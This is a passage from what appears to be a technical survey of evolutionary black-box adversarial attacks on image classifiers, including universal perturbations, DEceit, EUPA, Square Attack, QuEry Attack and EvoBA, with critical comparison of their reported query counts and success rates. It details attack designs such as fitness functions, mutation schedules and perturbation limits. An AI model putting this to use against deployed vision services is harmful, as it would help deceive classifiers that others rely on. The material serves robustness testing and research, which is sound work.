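
The correct label is more certain when the generator produces only part of the image. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) uses an evolution strategy to search a generator's latent space for a patch that stops an object detector from finding a person. The rest of the scene comes from a camera, so a person is clearly present. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (2023) explains that the group chose to search latent vectors because the latent space is relatively small, while the space of possible patches is huge.

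For whole pictures, a tester can estimate the label error by asking several people to name the object in each of a random sample of the reported successes. The tester mixes in pictures that the classifier labelled as requested and doesn't tell people the requested class. If their answers don't match the requested class for 40 of 200 reported successes, about a fifth of the reported classifier errors are probably failures of the generator.

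## Finding one perturbation that works on many images

The attacks on photographs described so far repeat the search for every picture. A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on many pictures, including ones not used in the search. Finding it usually takes far more queries than attacking one picture, but afterwards the attacker can add the same pattern to any new picture without querying the model again.

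Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist for the ImageNet networks of the time. Their white-box method goes through 10,000 images. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the network on an image, the method adds the smallest extra change that fools it, then pulls the pattern back within the size limit. With an L∞ limit of 10 for pixel values from 0 to 255, one pattern changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. Going through the images in a different order produced a very different pattern that also worked. This is encouraging for an evolutionary search, which needs to find only one of many solutions.

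### Fooling rate and error rate

Researchers usually report a fooling rate, the share of pictures whose predicted label changes when the perturbation δ is added:

fooling rate = (number of pictures with label(x + δ) ≠ label(x)) / (number of pictures)

This formula doesn't use the true label, so a tester can measure the rate on unlabelled pictures. The rate differs from the error rate, which measures how often the network's label is wrong. The table gives an invented result for 100 pictures, 70 of which the network originally classified correctly.

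| Original label | Label after the perturbation | Pictures | Fooled? | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 28 | No | No |
| Right | Wrong | 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Same wrong label | 14 | No | Yes |
| Wrong | Different wrong label | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | Yes | No |

The fooling rate is 58%, the error rate is 68%, and accuracy has fallen 38 points, from 70% to 32%. The attack success rate, measured only on images the network originally classified correctly, is 42 out of 70, or 60%. All four figures describe the same perturbation, so a tester has to know which one each paper reports before comparing their results.

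### Scoring each candidate on a batch

In a universal attack, a candidate's fitness is its average result over a batch of pictures, so each generation takes one query per candidate per picture. With 50 candidates and 500 pictures, that is 25,000 queries per generation, or 2.5 million over 100 generations. Recording each picture's original label adds only 500 queries.

Using a smaller batch saves queries but makes the scores less reliable. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true fooling rate of 50%, and their measured rates differ only by chance. The candidate that looks best will then score well above 50%:

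| Batch size | Queries per generation | Standard error of a score | Expected score of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,200 | 6.3 points | 64% |
| 500 | 25,000 | 2.2 points | 55% |
| 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.4 points | 51% |

These figures treat the errors in the candidates' scores as independent. Scoring candidates on the same pictures partly correlates those errors, which makes comparisons more reliable, but a batch of 64 is still small. Suppose candidate B truly fools the classifier on 54% of pictures and candidate A on 50%, and their results differ on a fifth of pictures. A will score higher than B about 20% of the time on a batch of 64 and about 2% of the time on a batch of 500.

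A search that keeps the same small batch can also overfit, finding a pattern that works on those pictures and few others. Even with gradients, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed many pictures. A pattern built from 500 pictures fooled GoogLeNet on just over 30% of new ones, compared with 79% for a pattern built from 10,000. The final fooling rate should therefore be measured on pictures the search never used.

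Changing the batch during the run reduces overfitting, but candidates that survive from earlier generations keep their scores from the old batch. If that batch was easy, a survivor can outrank better children, so the search has to rescore survivors on the new batch and count the extra queries.

*You Only Query Once* (2021) presents two algorithms that query each picture only once or twice. On every ImageNet network tested except Inception v3, both algorithms found perturbations that caused errors on more than 60% of pictures. This approach limits the number of queries per picture rather than the total, so it suits a tester who has plenty of pictures.

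### DEceit: evolving a chosen number of pixels

*Universal Perturbation Generation for Black-box Attack Using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Wang, Shi and Han, 24th International Conference on Pattern Recognition, 2018) was an early use of evolution for this task. The later studies below do not compare their results with it. Evolution can also find universal changes other than an added pattern. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021) evolves a sequence of ordinary photo filters to apply to every image, and considers both how often the attack succeeds and how often a detector catches it.

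DEceit, presented by Ghosh, Mullick and colleagues in *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability*, uses differential evolution and lets the user choose how many pixels to change. It describes each altered pixel with five numbers, two for the position and three for the change in colour. The one-pixel attack also uses five, but its last three give a new colour. Changing ten pixels takes 50 numbers, and changing all 50,176 pixels of an ImageNet picture takes 250,880. Two fifths of those are positions, which are unnecessary when the search covers every pixel.

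DEceit measures fitness as the number of pictures whose predicted label changes, so it needs only the predicted labels. A label gives little guidance on a single picture, but counting the changes over 20,000 pictures gives a detailed score.

The search makes each child in three steps:

1. Set F to 0.5 or 2 at random and apply the differential evolution formula. The starting point is either a random candidate or the best one, and the search switches between the two for a given parent whenever the last child failed to replace that parent.
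2. Average the result with the parent, entry by entry.
3. Replace any value outside its permitted range with a random one inside it.

Apart from the rounding of positions, only the last step can take the search outside the 49 dimensions that 50 candidates can span, out of a total of 250,880. If the starting colour changes are spread evenly over the permitted range, about 29% of a first-generation child's colour changes need replacing when F is 2, but only 2% when F is 0.5. The larger F may therefore help mainly by adding new random values.

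Ghosh and colleagues ran 50 candidates for 50 generations and scored each on 20,000 training images, or about 51 million queries. They measured the fooling rate on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and took the median of 11 runs.

| Pixels changed | Share of the picture | Largest change, out of 255 | VGG16 | Inception v3 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 128 | 46.79% | 44.23% | 44.44% |
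| 100 | 0.2% | 30 | 56.22% | 52.86% | 54.55% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 62.05% | 53.11% | 57.69% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 10 | 65.66% | 59.55% | 61.56% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 10 | 68.95% | 63.25% | 66.89% |
| 50,176 | 100% | 10 | 83.96% | 83.03% | 84.96% |

With every pixel changed, DEceit had a higher fooling rate than the white-box method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which reached about 78% on VGG16 and 79% on GoogLeNet with the same limit on the permitted change. The effect of the number of pixels alone is harder to judge, because the permitted change shrinks as the number grows. Only the last three rows have the same limit, and in those, going from a tenth of the pixels to all of them raised the fooling rate by 18 to 23 percentage points.

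In a separate test with ten pixels, differential evolution outperformed a genetic algorithm and CMA-ES. Switching F or the starting point alone improved results marginally, while switching both improved them considerably.

### Reasons to doubt the ten-pixel result

It would be remarkable if the same ten pixels could change the labels of nearly half of all pictures. When *Consensus-based optimization* tested one-pixel attacks on Inception v3 and VGG16, a separate search for each picture succeeded on only 7% to 11%. Ten pixels give an attack much more freedom than one, but here their positions and colour changes are the same for every picture. The changes also seem to have been faint, since the signal-to-noise ratio reported for VGG16 implies that the ten pixels changed by only about 10 colour steps on average, although the limit was 128.

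The tests with denoising filters add to the doubt. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median value of its neighbourhood, so it should remove most of a perturbation made of isolated pixels. Yet the fooling rate on VGG16 only fell from 46.79% to 37.16%. The filter alters the whole picture, so it may have changed many of the labels. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how often it changes the labels of clean pictures, which would show the size of this effect.

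They also argue that the attack survives the filters because its fooling rate stays above the networks' normal error rate. That comparison makes sense only if the rate counts errors against the true label, but the paper clearly defines the fooling rate by changed labels, which makes it zero for unperturbed pictures. The published rates may count errors against the true label anyway, though this is a guess. If they do, the ten-pixel result is easier to believe, because GoogLeNet mislabels about 30% of clean pictures and 44.44% would be a rise of only 14 points. Anyone re-running the attack can check their code with an all-zero perturbation, which must give a fooling rate of zero.

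### Transfer between networks

Ghosh and colleagues also applied each perturbation to networks that the search had not queried. The table gives fooling rates for VGG16 and GoogLeNet:

| Pixels changed | VGG16, evolved on VGG16 | VGG16, evolved on GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet, evolved on GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet, evolved on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.79% | 45.49% | 44.44% | 42.97% |
| 5,000 | 65.66% | 65.21% | 61.56% | 60.55% |
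| 50,176 | 83.96% | 81.25% | 84.96% | 84.56% |

The choice of network for the search made hardly any difference. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the black-box setting and an efficient search. Another explanation is that much of the rate comes from errors the networks make anyway or from a general sensitivity to noise, neither of which depends on which network was used to evolve the pattern. Testing random patterns with the same number of pixels and the same strength would help separate these explanations.

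The white-box perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues transferred much less well. The one built on VGG16 fooled GoogLeNet on 56.5% of pictures, and the one built on GoogLeNet fooled VGG16 on 39.2%. The DEceit paper reports 72.07% and 70.25% for the same white-box method and networks. The two studies evidently measured transfer differently, so DEceit's advantage over the white-box method is uncertain.

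DEceit can also attack a single image, using a batch of one. Ghosh and colleagues report 100% success on Inception v3 with an average of 535 queries, compared with 11,081 for GenAttack, but DEceit's attack was untargeted, unlike GenAttack's. The result is puzzling because the fitness for a single image is zero until the label changes, so the search as described would have no guidance before its first success.

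### The Evolutionary Universal Perturbation Attack

The Evolutionary Universal Perturbation Attack (EUPA) uses a genetic algorithm in which each entry of the perturbation is a whole number of colour steps. In *Deep Learning Security Breach by Evolutionary Universal Perturbation Attack (EUPA)*, Gupta, Khosravy and colleagues (2024) compared two versions on GoogLeNet. One maximises misclassification and gives no reward to a candidate with any entry outside fixed bounds. The other keeps a Pareto front of candidates that trade off misclassification against visibility.

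They found the version with fixed bounds more effective. They say this is because making a perturbation fainter gains nothing once it is below the visibility limit. EUPA also has a cleaning step after crossover, which sets some entries to zero at random to make the pattern fainter.

Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, redesigned the method, starting from the version of EUPA with fixed bounds. They write in one place that the Pareto version did better, but elsewhere agree that it did worse. Their first change is to store the perturbation as floating-point numbers, the form in which current networks take their input. They expect this to allow smooth, gradient-like changes, but their mutation replaces an entry with a new random value and their crossover copies each entry from one parent or the other, so neither makes small adjustments. They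 tried adding small amounts to existing entries but found it too slow, so the main benefit of the new encoding is probably convenience.

The second change replaces the all-or-nothing limit with a penalty:

fitness = Γ(δ) − λ max(0, ‖δ‖ − ε_g)

Γ is the misclassification rate on the batch, ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the perturbation, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises any excess over the limit ε_g. If λ were 0.01, a perturbation five units over the limit would lose 0.05 from its score, about as much as three misclassified images add in a batch of 64. Because the penalty grows with the excess, a candidate slightly over the limit can still become a parent.

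The limit shrinks over the G generations of a run:

ε_g = 85 × (35/85)^(g/G)

It starts at 85, reaches about 55 halfway through, and ends at 35. The search can thus use strong noise early on to find a pattern that works, but must make it fainter in later generations. The share of candidates that mutate also falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the crossover probability from 0.9 to 0.4. Mutation gives new values to about 750 of a candidate's 150,528 entries.

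Wang and colleagues also turned off elitism. With it on, a strong pattern from the first generation ranked first for the whole run, since cleaning and mutation affected only its children. They blame the shrinking limit, which fell faster than the children's size. The old pattern may also have kept its score from the looser early limit. In that case, scoring it again in each generation would have solved the problem with 64 extra queries and kept the benefits of elitism.

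Without elitism, the cleaning step could weaken the whole population indefinitely, so the new method skips cleaning in any generation whose perturbations are already within the limit.

The search moves to a new batch of 64 pictures every four generations. Changing the batch every generation made the scores too erratic for steady progress. A run of 64 generations uses 16 batches, or 1,024 pictures, and takes about 205,000 queries with a population of 50.

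### What the redesign gained

Wang and colleagues evolved one perturbation on GoogLeNet and applied it to three ImageNet networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer design than the convolutional networks used in most of these studies.

| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy with the perturbation | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% | 29.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% | 45.2 |
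| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 22.9 |

By their account, the original EUPA lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6% after 1,408 generations, with a mean squared change of 394, or about 20 colour steps per entry. The new method reached 40.6% in 64 generations, with a mean squared change under 50, or about 7 steps. The perturbation is clearly fainter, and the number of generations fell by a factor of 22. The number of queries may have fallen by more or less than that, because it also depends on the population and batch sizes in the two studies.

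Wang and colleagues made all the changes at once, so the comparison does not show which one helped. They also do not state how many images they used to measure accuracy with the perturbation.

The search seems to have made the noise fainter without making it much more effective. During the run, the L2 size fell from about 110 to about 40, still above the final limit of 35. Misclassification rose from 33 of 64 images (51.56%) in the first generation to 35 of 64 (54.69%) in the last. The difference is only two images, on different batches, though Wang and colleagues present it as an increase in effectiveness. GoogLeNet would normally mislabel about 19 of 64 clean images, so most of the extra errors were already there in the first generation, when the noise was strong and almost random.

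The experiment lacks a control that uses random noise with an L2 size of 40. If that noise lowered accuracy much less than the evolved pattern did, the difference would be due to the search. This control matters more because the pattern did more damage on ResNet-50 than on the network it evolved on, which could mean that ResNet-50 is more sensitive to noise of this kind.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method can outperform existing universal attacks, but they do not compare it with DEceit, whose published results on GoogLeNet are better. GoogLeNet still labels 40.6% of pictures correctly under the new method's perturbation, so the method's fooling rate can exceed 59.4% only by the share of pictures whose mistaken labels the perturbation corrects. DEceit reports a fooling rate of 84.96% with a mean squared change of about 31, and its rate would still be higher if it counted errors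 against the true label. DEceit also kept every entry within 10 colour steps, while the new method lets an entry move by its standard deviation across the training pictures, typically more than 50 steps. However, DEceit used about 250 times as many queries as the new method.

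## Checking whether a population is worth its queries

The redesigned universal attack had no random-noise control, so some of the errors it caused might have occurred without evolutionary search. The same doubt applies to attacks on single images. An evolutionary attack uses a query for nearly every candidate it generates, and its success rate doesn't show whether a simpler method would have done as well with the same number of queries.

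A fair test of an evolutionary attack compares it with simpler methods. Random sampling draws new perturbations within the limit without using earlier results, so it shows how many pictures need no search. A single-candidate search makes one random change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves. If it uses the same kind of mutation as the evolutionary attack, any remaining difference comes from the population, selection and crossover. Gradient estimation uses queries to estimate a direction for changing the perturbation instead of comparing candidates.

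A fair comparison gives every method the same perturbation size limit, images, query budget and model outputs. Alzantot and colleagues report that the label-only Boundary Attack needed about 72 times as many queries as GenAttack on an undefended ImageNet network. GenAttack uses the class probabilities, so the difference reflects both a better method and more information.

### Counting the failures

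Many papers calculate the average or median number of queries over successful attacks only. In this invented example, two attacks try the same seven pictures with a budget of 10,000 queries each:

| Picture, easiest first | Queries, single candidate | Queries, population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | failed | 600 |
| 5 | failed | 1,500 |
| 6 | failed | 4,000 |
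| 7 | failed | 9,000 |

The median query count over successes is 60 for the single candidate and 600 for the population, but this tenfold gap overstates the single candidate's efficiency because its median leaves out the four hardest pictures, on which it failed. On the three pictures that both attacks solved, the medians are 60 and 120, a factor of two. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the single candidate averages 5,743 queries over all seven pictures and the population averages 2,214, which makes the population more efficient.

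The most informative report gives the share of pictures solved within each query budget. Here the single candidate solves three pictures within 100 queries and no more within 10,000. The population solves one within 100 queries, four within 1,000 and seven within 10,000. The better attack therefore depends on the query budget.

### The one-pixel control

Su and colleagues compared their one-pixel attack with random changes to single pixels, using untargeted attacks on the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10:

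| | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Difference in percentage points | 19.01 | 31.13 | 47.96 |

VGG16 was only slightly harder to fool than the other two networks with differential evolution, but much harder with the random changes used as a control. On the all-convolutional network, random changes succeeded nearly three quarters as often as differential evolution.

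The size of the gap between differential evolution and random search is uncertain because the stated budgets don't agree. Su and colleagues write that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. But they also write that the random search tried 100 changes per picture, while differential evolution's 400 candidates over 100 generations make about 40,000 evaluations. Each untargeted result for differential evolution also relied on nine targeted runs, which would raise its budget further.

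If the random search really had only 100 tries, the comparison is weak evidence that evolution helps. Suppose one in every 10,000 random changes would fool the network on a given image. A random search would find one about 1% of the time with 100 tries, and about 98% of the time with 40,000. So a larger budget could have closed much of the gap. If both methods had 80,000 evaluations, the gap on VGG16 is strong evidence for differential evolution.

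Su and colleagues also give no random control for the original CIFAR-10 test set, where differential evolution succeeded much less often. The 2025 re-run on ImageNet pictures, described earlier, is better evidence. With the same budget, differential evolution succeeded more than twice as often as a single-candidate strategy on VGG16 and AlexNet. A population seems useful for this task, perhaps because a single candidate that starts at the wrong pixel gets little guidance toward the right one.

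### GenAttack's 237-fold saving

Alzantot and colleagues state that GenAttack needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on ImageNet, though the ratio of their reported medians is 236. ZOO, which estimates the gradient one entry at a time, was the leading black-box attack before GenAttack. The table also includes two gradient-estimating attacks from the same period that are more efficient than ZOO: AutoZOOM and the natural evolution strategy (NES) of Ilyas and colleagues. All figures are for Inception-v3.

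| Attack | Success rate | Median queries over successes | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 18% | 2,611,456 | 0.05 on average |
| GenAttack | 100% | 11,081 | 0.05 |
| AutoZOOM | not given | 13,099 | 0.75 |
| NES | not given | 14,737 | 0.05 |

The ratio of 236 is based on all 100 pictures for GenAttack but only the 18 on which ZOO succeeded. Leaving out the failures makes ZOO look better than it was. GenAttack was also limited to a million queries, which is less than ZOO's median, so ZOO would have succeeded on at most nine pictures with the same limit. GenAttack was clearly the better attack, but 236 is not a reliable measure of how much better.

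ZOO's counts may also include queries made after it had fooled the network, because ZOO can keep running after it succeeds, whereas GenAttack stops. ZOO's median counts on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 are 2,118,222 and 2,064,798, nearly the same even though a CIFAR-10 picture has about four times as many entries. It looks more as if ZOO ran for a fixed number of steps than as if it stopped at its first success. Alzantot and colleagues describe the medians as the queries necessary for success, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the reported 2,126-fold and 2,568-fold reductions in queries on these two datasets are also too high.

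GenAttack's advantage over the newer attacks is much smaller. Its median query count is 15% below AutoZOOM's and 25% below that of NES. AutoZOOM made much larger changes, with an L∞ size of 0.75, which exceeded GenAttack's limit. NES had the same limit as GenAttack and made slightly smaller changes by L2. In their own test of NES, Ilyas and colleagues found a median almost as low as GenAttack's. Without success rates for AutoZOOM and NES, even these smaller gaps are hard to interpret.

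How an attack represents the noise matters more here than whether it uses a population. Without the smaller noise grid and the shrinking mutations, GenAttack needed about seven times as many queries as either newer rival. Alzantot and colleagues took the idea of a smaller search space from AutoZOOM.

### Square Attack: one candidate and a well-chosen change

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, published at a conference in 2020, showed how far a single candidate can go. Their score-based attack has no population and no crossover. The untargeted version with an L∞ limit works as follows:

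1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
3. Clip the result to the limit and to the legal pixel range.
4. Query the classifier. The score is the correct class's score minus that of its strongest rival.
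5. Keep the new picture if its score is lower, and otherwise return to the previous one. Stop when the label changes or the budget runs out.

Adding 2ε and then clipping gives every pixel in the square the same change. An entry at −ε moves to +ε, and an entry already at +ε goes to 3ε and is clipped back to +ε. Except for entries near black or white, the change to every entry of the picture stays at −ε or +ε throughout. The attack therefore only has to find the right signs, as BMI-FGSM does, but it changes them in blocks.

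The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves the share of the picture that a square covers after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. If the first square covers a tenth of a picture 224 pixels wide, its side is 71 pixels. The side shrinks to 50 pixels after ten queries and to 4 after 8,000.

Under an L2 limit, the attack chooses two squares, removes the change from one, and uses the norm this frees to strengthen the change in the other. Changing one square alone would increase the L2 norm of the whole perturbation.

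On ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than an earlier attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly that estimates the signs of the gradient. These averages cover only successful untargeted attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues also report a higher success rate for Square Attack, so its average probably includes harder images, and the comparison may understate its advantage.

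Andriushchenko and colleagues give two reasons for Square Attack's design. Uniform square changes suit the small square filters of convolutional networks, and these networks are also sensitive to the thin stripes. The tiled evolution strategies described earlier also use squares but keep them on a fixed grid, while Square Attack can place them anywhere. They also prove that, if the function is smooth, random search of this general kind approaches a point where the gradient is zero. The proof doesn't apply directly to the L∞ version, and such a point may not be an adversarial image, so the experiments are the better evidence.

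Square Attack is a (1+1) evolution strategy, so calling it random search or evolution makes no practical difference. It shows that an attack can be efficient without a population, so a new evolutionary attack with an L∞ limit should have to beat it.

### The same moves with a population of 70

QuEry Attack, introduced in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022), comes close to isolating the effect of a population. It uses the striped start and the square changes from Square Attack in a genetic algorithm with 70 candidates. The algorithm minimises Square Attack's score plus the L2 size of the change.

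The algorithm copies the best candidate into the next generation, then repeats a cycle 23 times to fill the other 69 places. Each cycle selects two parents and produces two children by two-point crossover, which flattens the parents' images into lists and swaps the section between two random points. One child enters the next generation unchanged, along with a mutated copy of each child.

The algorithm selects each parent by a tournament of 25 candidates. If all 25 are different, the parent is one of the three best candidates in the population 74% of the time, so the search concentrates on a few good candidates, much as GenAttack does at a low temperature.

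Lapid and colleagues attacked 200 correctly classified images per dataset, with up to 84,000 queries per image on ImageNet and 42,000 on CIFAR-10. The table gives success rates and median query counts for their smallest L∞ limit, 6/255.

| Dataset and network | QuEry Attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 99.5%, 276 queries | 99.0%, 263 queries |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100%, 211 queries | 99.0%, 248 queries |
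| ImageNet, VGG16 | 100%, 77 queries | 100%, 86 queries |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 91.0%, 428 queries | 95.5%, 776 queries |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.0%, 565 queries | 87.0%, 449 queries |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 95.5%, 741 queries | 88.5%, 890 queries |

On ImageNet the two attacks are nearly equal. QuEry Attack's median query count is 5% higher on one network and 10% to 15% lower on the others, and the success rates differ by at most two images out of 200. So the population and crossover made little difference there, although Lapid and colleagues conclude that their attack is superior.

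The CIFAR-10 results seem to favour the population more, but the Square Attack control looks faulty. Its success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 95.5% to 89.5% as the perturbation limit rose from 6 to 24. Every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so the rate should have risen, as QuEry Attack's did. The cause may be the settings or the software. Lapid and colleagues used a general library for their comparisons and report that they had trouble running much of the field's software.

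The QuEry Attack paper also compares its method with AdversarialPSO, which moves a swarm of candidates through the search space. For technical reasons, the researchers ran AdversarialPSO only on Inception-v3 for ImageNet and on its own networks for the other datasets, then copied the results into the rows for every network. The paper discloses this, but the ResNet-50 and VGG16 rows don't show how AdversarialPSO performs on those networks.

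With larger limits, QuEry Attack often succeeded before any evolution took place. The first generation takes 70 queries, so a median of 70 or less means that random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the pictures. This happened in 18 of the 26 combinations of dataset, network and limit. With a limit of 24 on ImageNet, the median was a single query. Lapid and colleagues recognise that the stripes are highly effective, but such results don't show whether evolution helps. A tester who wants to compare search methods should choose a limit small enough for random stripes to fail on most pictures.

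### EvoBA and SimBA

Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021) propose *EvoBA* as a simple baseline for attacks that change few pixels. Each generation has many candidates but only one parent. The attack chooses a random pixel, makes 30 copies of the parent image, each with a different random colour at that pixel, and queries them all. The copy with the lowest probability for the correct class becomes the next parent, even if that probability is higher than the old parent's.

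They compare it with SimBA, a single-candidate search that goes through the pixel values in random order. SimBA changes each by a fixed amount and keeps the change if the correct class becomes less likely. They also include a purely random attack that changes many pixels at once and starts again from the original picture after each failure. On a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, the results were:

| | Success rate | Average queries | Changed entries (L0) | L2 size |
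|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoBA | 100% | 178.6 | 17.7 | 1.82 |
| SimBA | 100% | 206.5 | 99.5 | 1.73 |
| Random attack | 69.5% | 161.2 | 97.2 | 3.89 |

EvoBA clearly changes fewer entries, about six pixels on average, but SimBA isn't designed to minimise that number. The 14% saving in queries is less certain, because Ilie and colleagues ran EvoBA on 2,000 pictures and SimBA on only 50. When they ran EvoBA ten times on 200 pictures, its average varied by about 3%. That variation reflects the randomness of the search, not the error from testing SimBA on so few pictures.

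With budgets below 112 queries, the random attack succeeded on more CIFAR-10 images than EvoBA did. Its success rate soon levelled off, whereas EvoBA kept succeeding on more images as the budget grew, so the evolutionary search helps mainly on the harder images.

On handwritten digits, Ilie and colleagues correct for the bias in averages that count only successful attacks. SimBA succeeded on 56% of pictures with an average of 196.9 queries, while a version of EvoBA with ten children succeeded on all of them with an average of 301.4. When they counted only the 56% of pictures on which EvoBA needed the fewest queries, its average fell to 192.8. This is better than comparing the raw averages, but the two groups may still contain different pictures. Comparing both attacks on the pictures that SimBA solved would avoid this.

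On ImageNet, EvoBA's best average was 1,242 queries, against 1,283 for the most efficient version of SimBA. This 3% saving isn't evidence that EvoBA needs fewer queries, because the SimBA figure comes from SimBA's original paper, EvoBA was tested on only 50 images, and EvoBA's perturbations were about twice as large in L2 norm.

Querying a generation together does save time. EvoBA took 1.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and SimBA took 26.2, with similar query counts. A network can process EvoBA's 30 candidates as one batch, while SimBA needs each result before choosing its next candidate. But a tester with many images can also run a single-candidate search on all of them at once and batch one query from each. The advantage is therefore greatest when the tester has few images to attack and a model that runs locally.

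### Comparing evolution strategies with each other

When Luo and colleagues compared CMA-ES with a genetic algorithm and two simpler evolution strategies, PEPG and OpenAI-ES, they tried two population sizes. Since every search ran until it succeeded, the results differ only in the size of the change. The table gives the average L2 size on handwritten digits:

| Algorithm | Population of 25 | Population of 100 |
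|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 1.95 | 1.79 |
| PEPG | 2.12 | 1.77 |
| OpenAI-ES | 1.95 | 1.66 |
| CMA-ES | 1.46 | 1.83 |

Of the algorithms compared, CMA-ES made the smallest changes with 25 candidates and the largest with 100, so Luo and colleagues' conclusion that it performs best depends on the population size. On CIFAR-10 they report results only for CMA-ES, and the larger population reduced the L2 size of the changes from 3.43 to 2.83. They suggest that large populations help more when there are more numbers to find. They give no query counts, so the results don't show whether the smaller changes justify four times as many queries per generation.

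Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) counted queries in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*. They attacked ImageNet networks with a (1+1) strategy, NES and CMA-ES, giving each the same L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. All three evolved noise on a 32 by 32 grid, which the attack enlarged to fit the image.

| Network and strategy | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all pictures | Median queries |
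|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, (1+1) | 80.2% | 38 | 2,006 | 3 |
| VGG16, NES | 94.9% | 332 | 829 | 3 |
| VGG16, CMA-ES | 100% | 156 | 156 | 3 |
| Inception-v3, (1+1) | 69.5% | 114 | 3,127 | 32 |
| Inception-v3, NES | 86.9% | 528 | 1,766 | 71 |
| Inception-v3, CMA-ES | 98.9% | 346 | 451 | 53 |

The two averages rank the strategies differently, as in the invented example. When only successes are counted, the (1+1) strategy needs about a quarter as many queries as CMA-ES on VGG16. When each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, it needs 13 times as many as CMA-ES. The median of 3 on VGG16 shows that almost any random noise fools that network on half the pictures.

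The strategies' results differ more on the harder tests. On ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.01, the success rates were 22.1% for the (1+1) strategy, 35.7% for NES and 83.5% for CMA-ES. In targeted attacks they were 6.2%, 4.2% and 77.1%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES may do better because it has a population of 25, while the other two handle one candidate at a time, but they say this needs further investigation.

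The settings probably explain part of the gap. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each NES step, and an estimate from a single sample is much noisier. The single-candidate result also depends on how the strategy mutates the candidate. In the 2019 study of tiled noise, which used the same limit and budget, a (1+1) strategy with occasional very large steps succeeded on over 95% of images on Inception-v3, compared with 69.5% for Qiu and colleagues' version. CMA-ES reached about 99% in both studies.

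CMA-ES also differs from the other two in learning which entries to change together, so its advantage may not come from the population. Testing it with several population sizes and a fixed query budget would help show whether the population or this learning matters. For now, CMA-ES on a small grid is a good choice for small limits and targeted attacks, and a single candidate with well-chosen changes is hard to outperform on easier tasks.

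### Where evolutionary attacks rank now

A benchmark can settle such questions by running many attacks in the same software. The largest is *BlackboxBench* (2023), by Zheng, Yan and colleagues, which covers 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. They name MCG as the best score-based attack and CISA as the best label-only attack, neither of which is evolutionary.

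MCG belongs to a group of attacks that use a surrogate, a separate model whose weights the attacker has. Zheng and colleagues find that this group needs the fewest queries and the smallest changes to the image, so a tester who has a good surrogate should start with these attacks. The ranking is less relevant to a test without a surrogate, because MCG uses information from the surrogate that GenAttack and Square Attack lack. Zheng and colleagues also find that newer designs such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resist query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Most of the query counts above come from older networks and are probably too low for current ones.

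More recent work doesn't fill the gap. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) benchmarks transfer attacks, not query-based ones, and individual attack papers still choose their own baselines. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports 100% success with a limit of 3,500 queries, while its baselines had 10,000. The unequal limits don't distort this comparison, because an attack that always succeeds within 3,500 queries would have the same result with a higher limit, but they would matter if it had failed on some images.

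There seems to be no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that ranks evolutionary attacks against the best alternatives on equal terms, so how they now compare is unknown. Single-candidate search remains a standard baseline. *STROKE* (2026), an attack that covers small parts of an image, includes a random search for patches among its baselines. It puts results copied from earlier papers in a separate table from its own re-runs, which use the same images, hardware and method of counting queries. Testers who can't re-run every baseline should also separate copied results from their own.

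## Testing models that reveal less, are defended or are sold as a service

Most of the attacks compared so far received class probabilities from undefended networks. A deployed model may return only a label, be built to resist attacks, or belong to a company that charges for each query. Each of these conditions changes what an evolutionary search can do and what its success rate means.

### When only the label comes back

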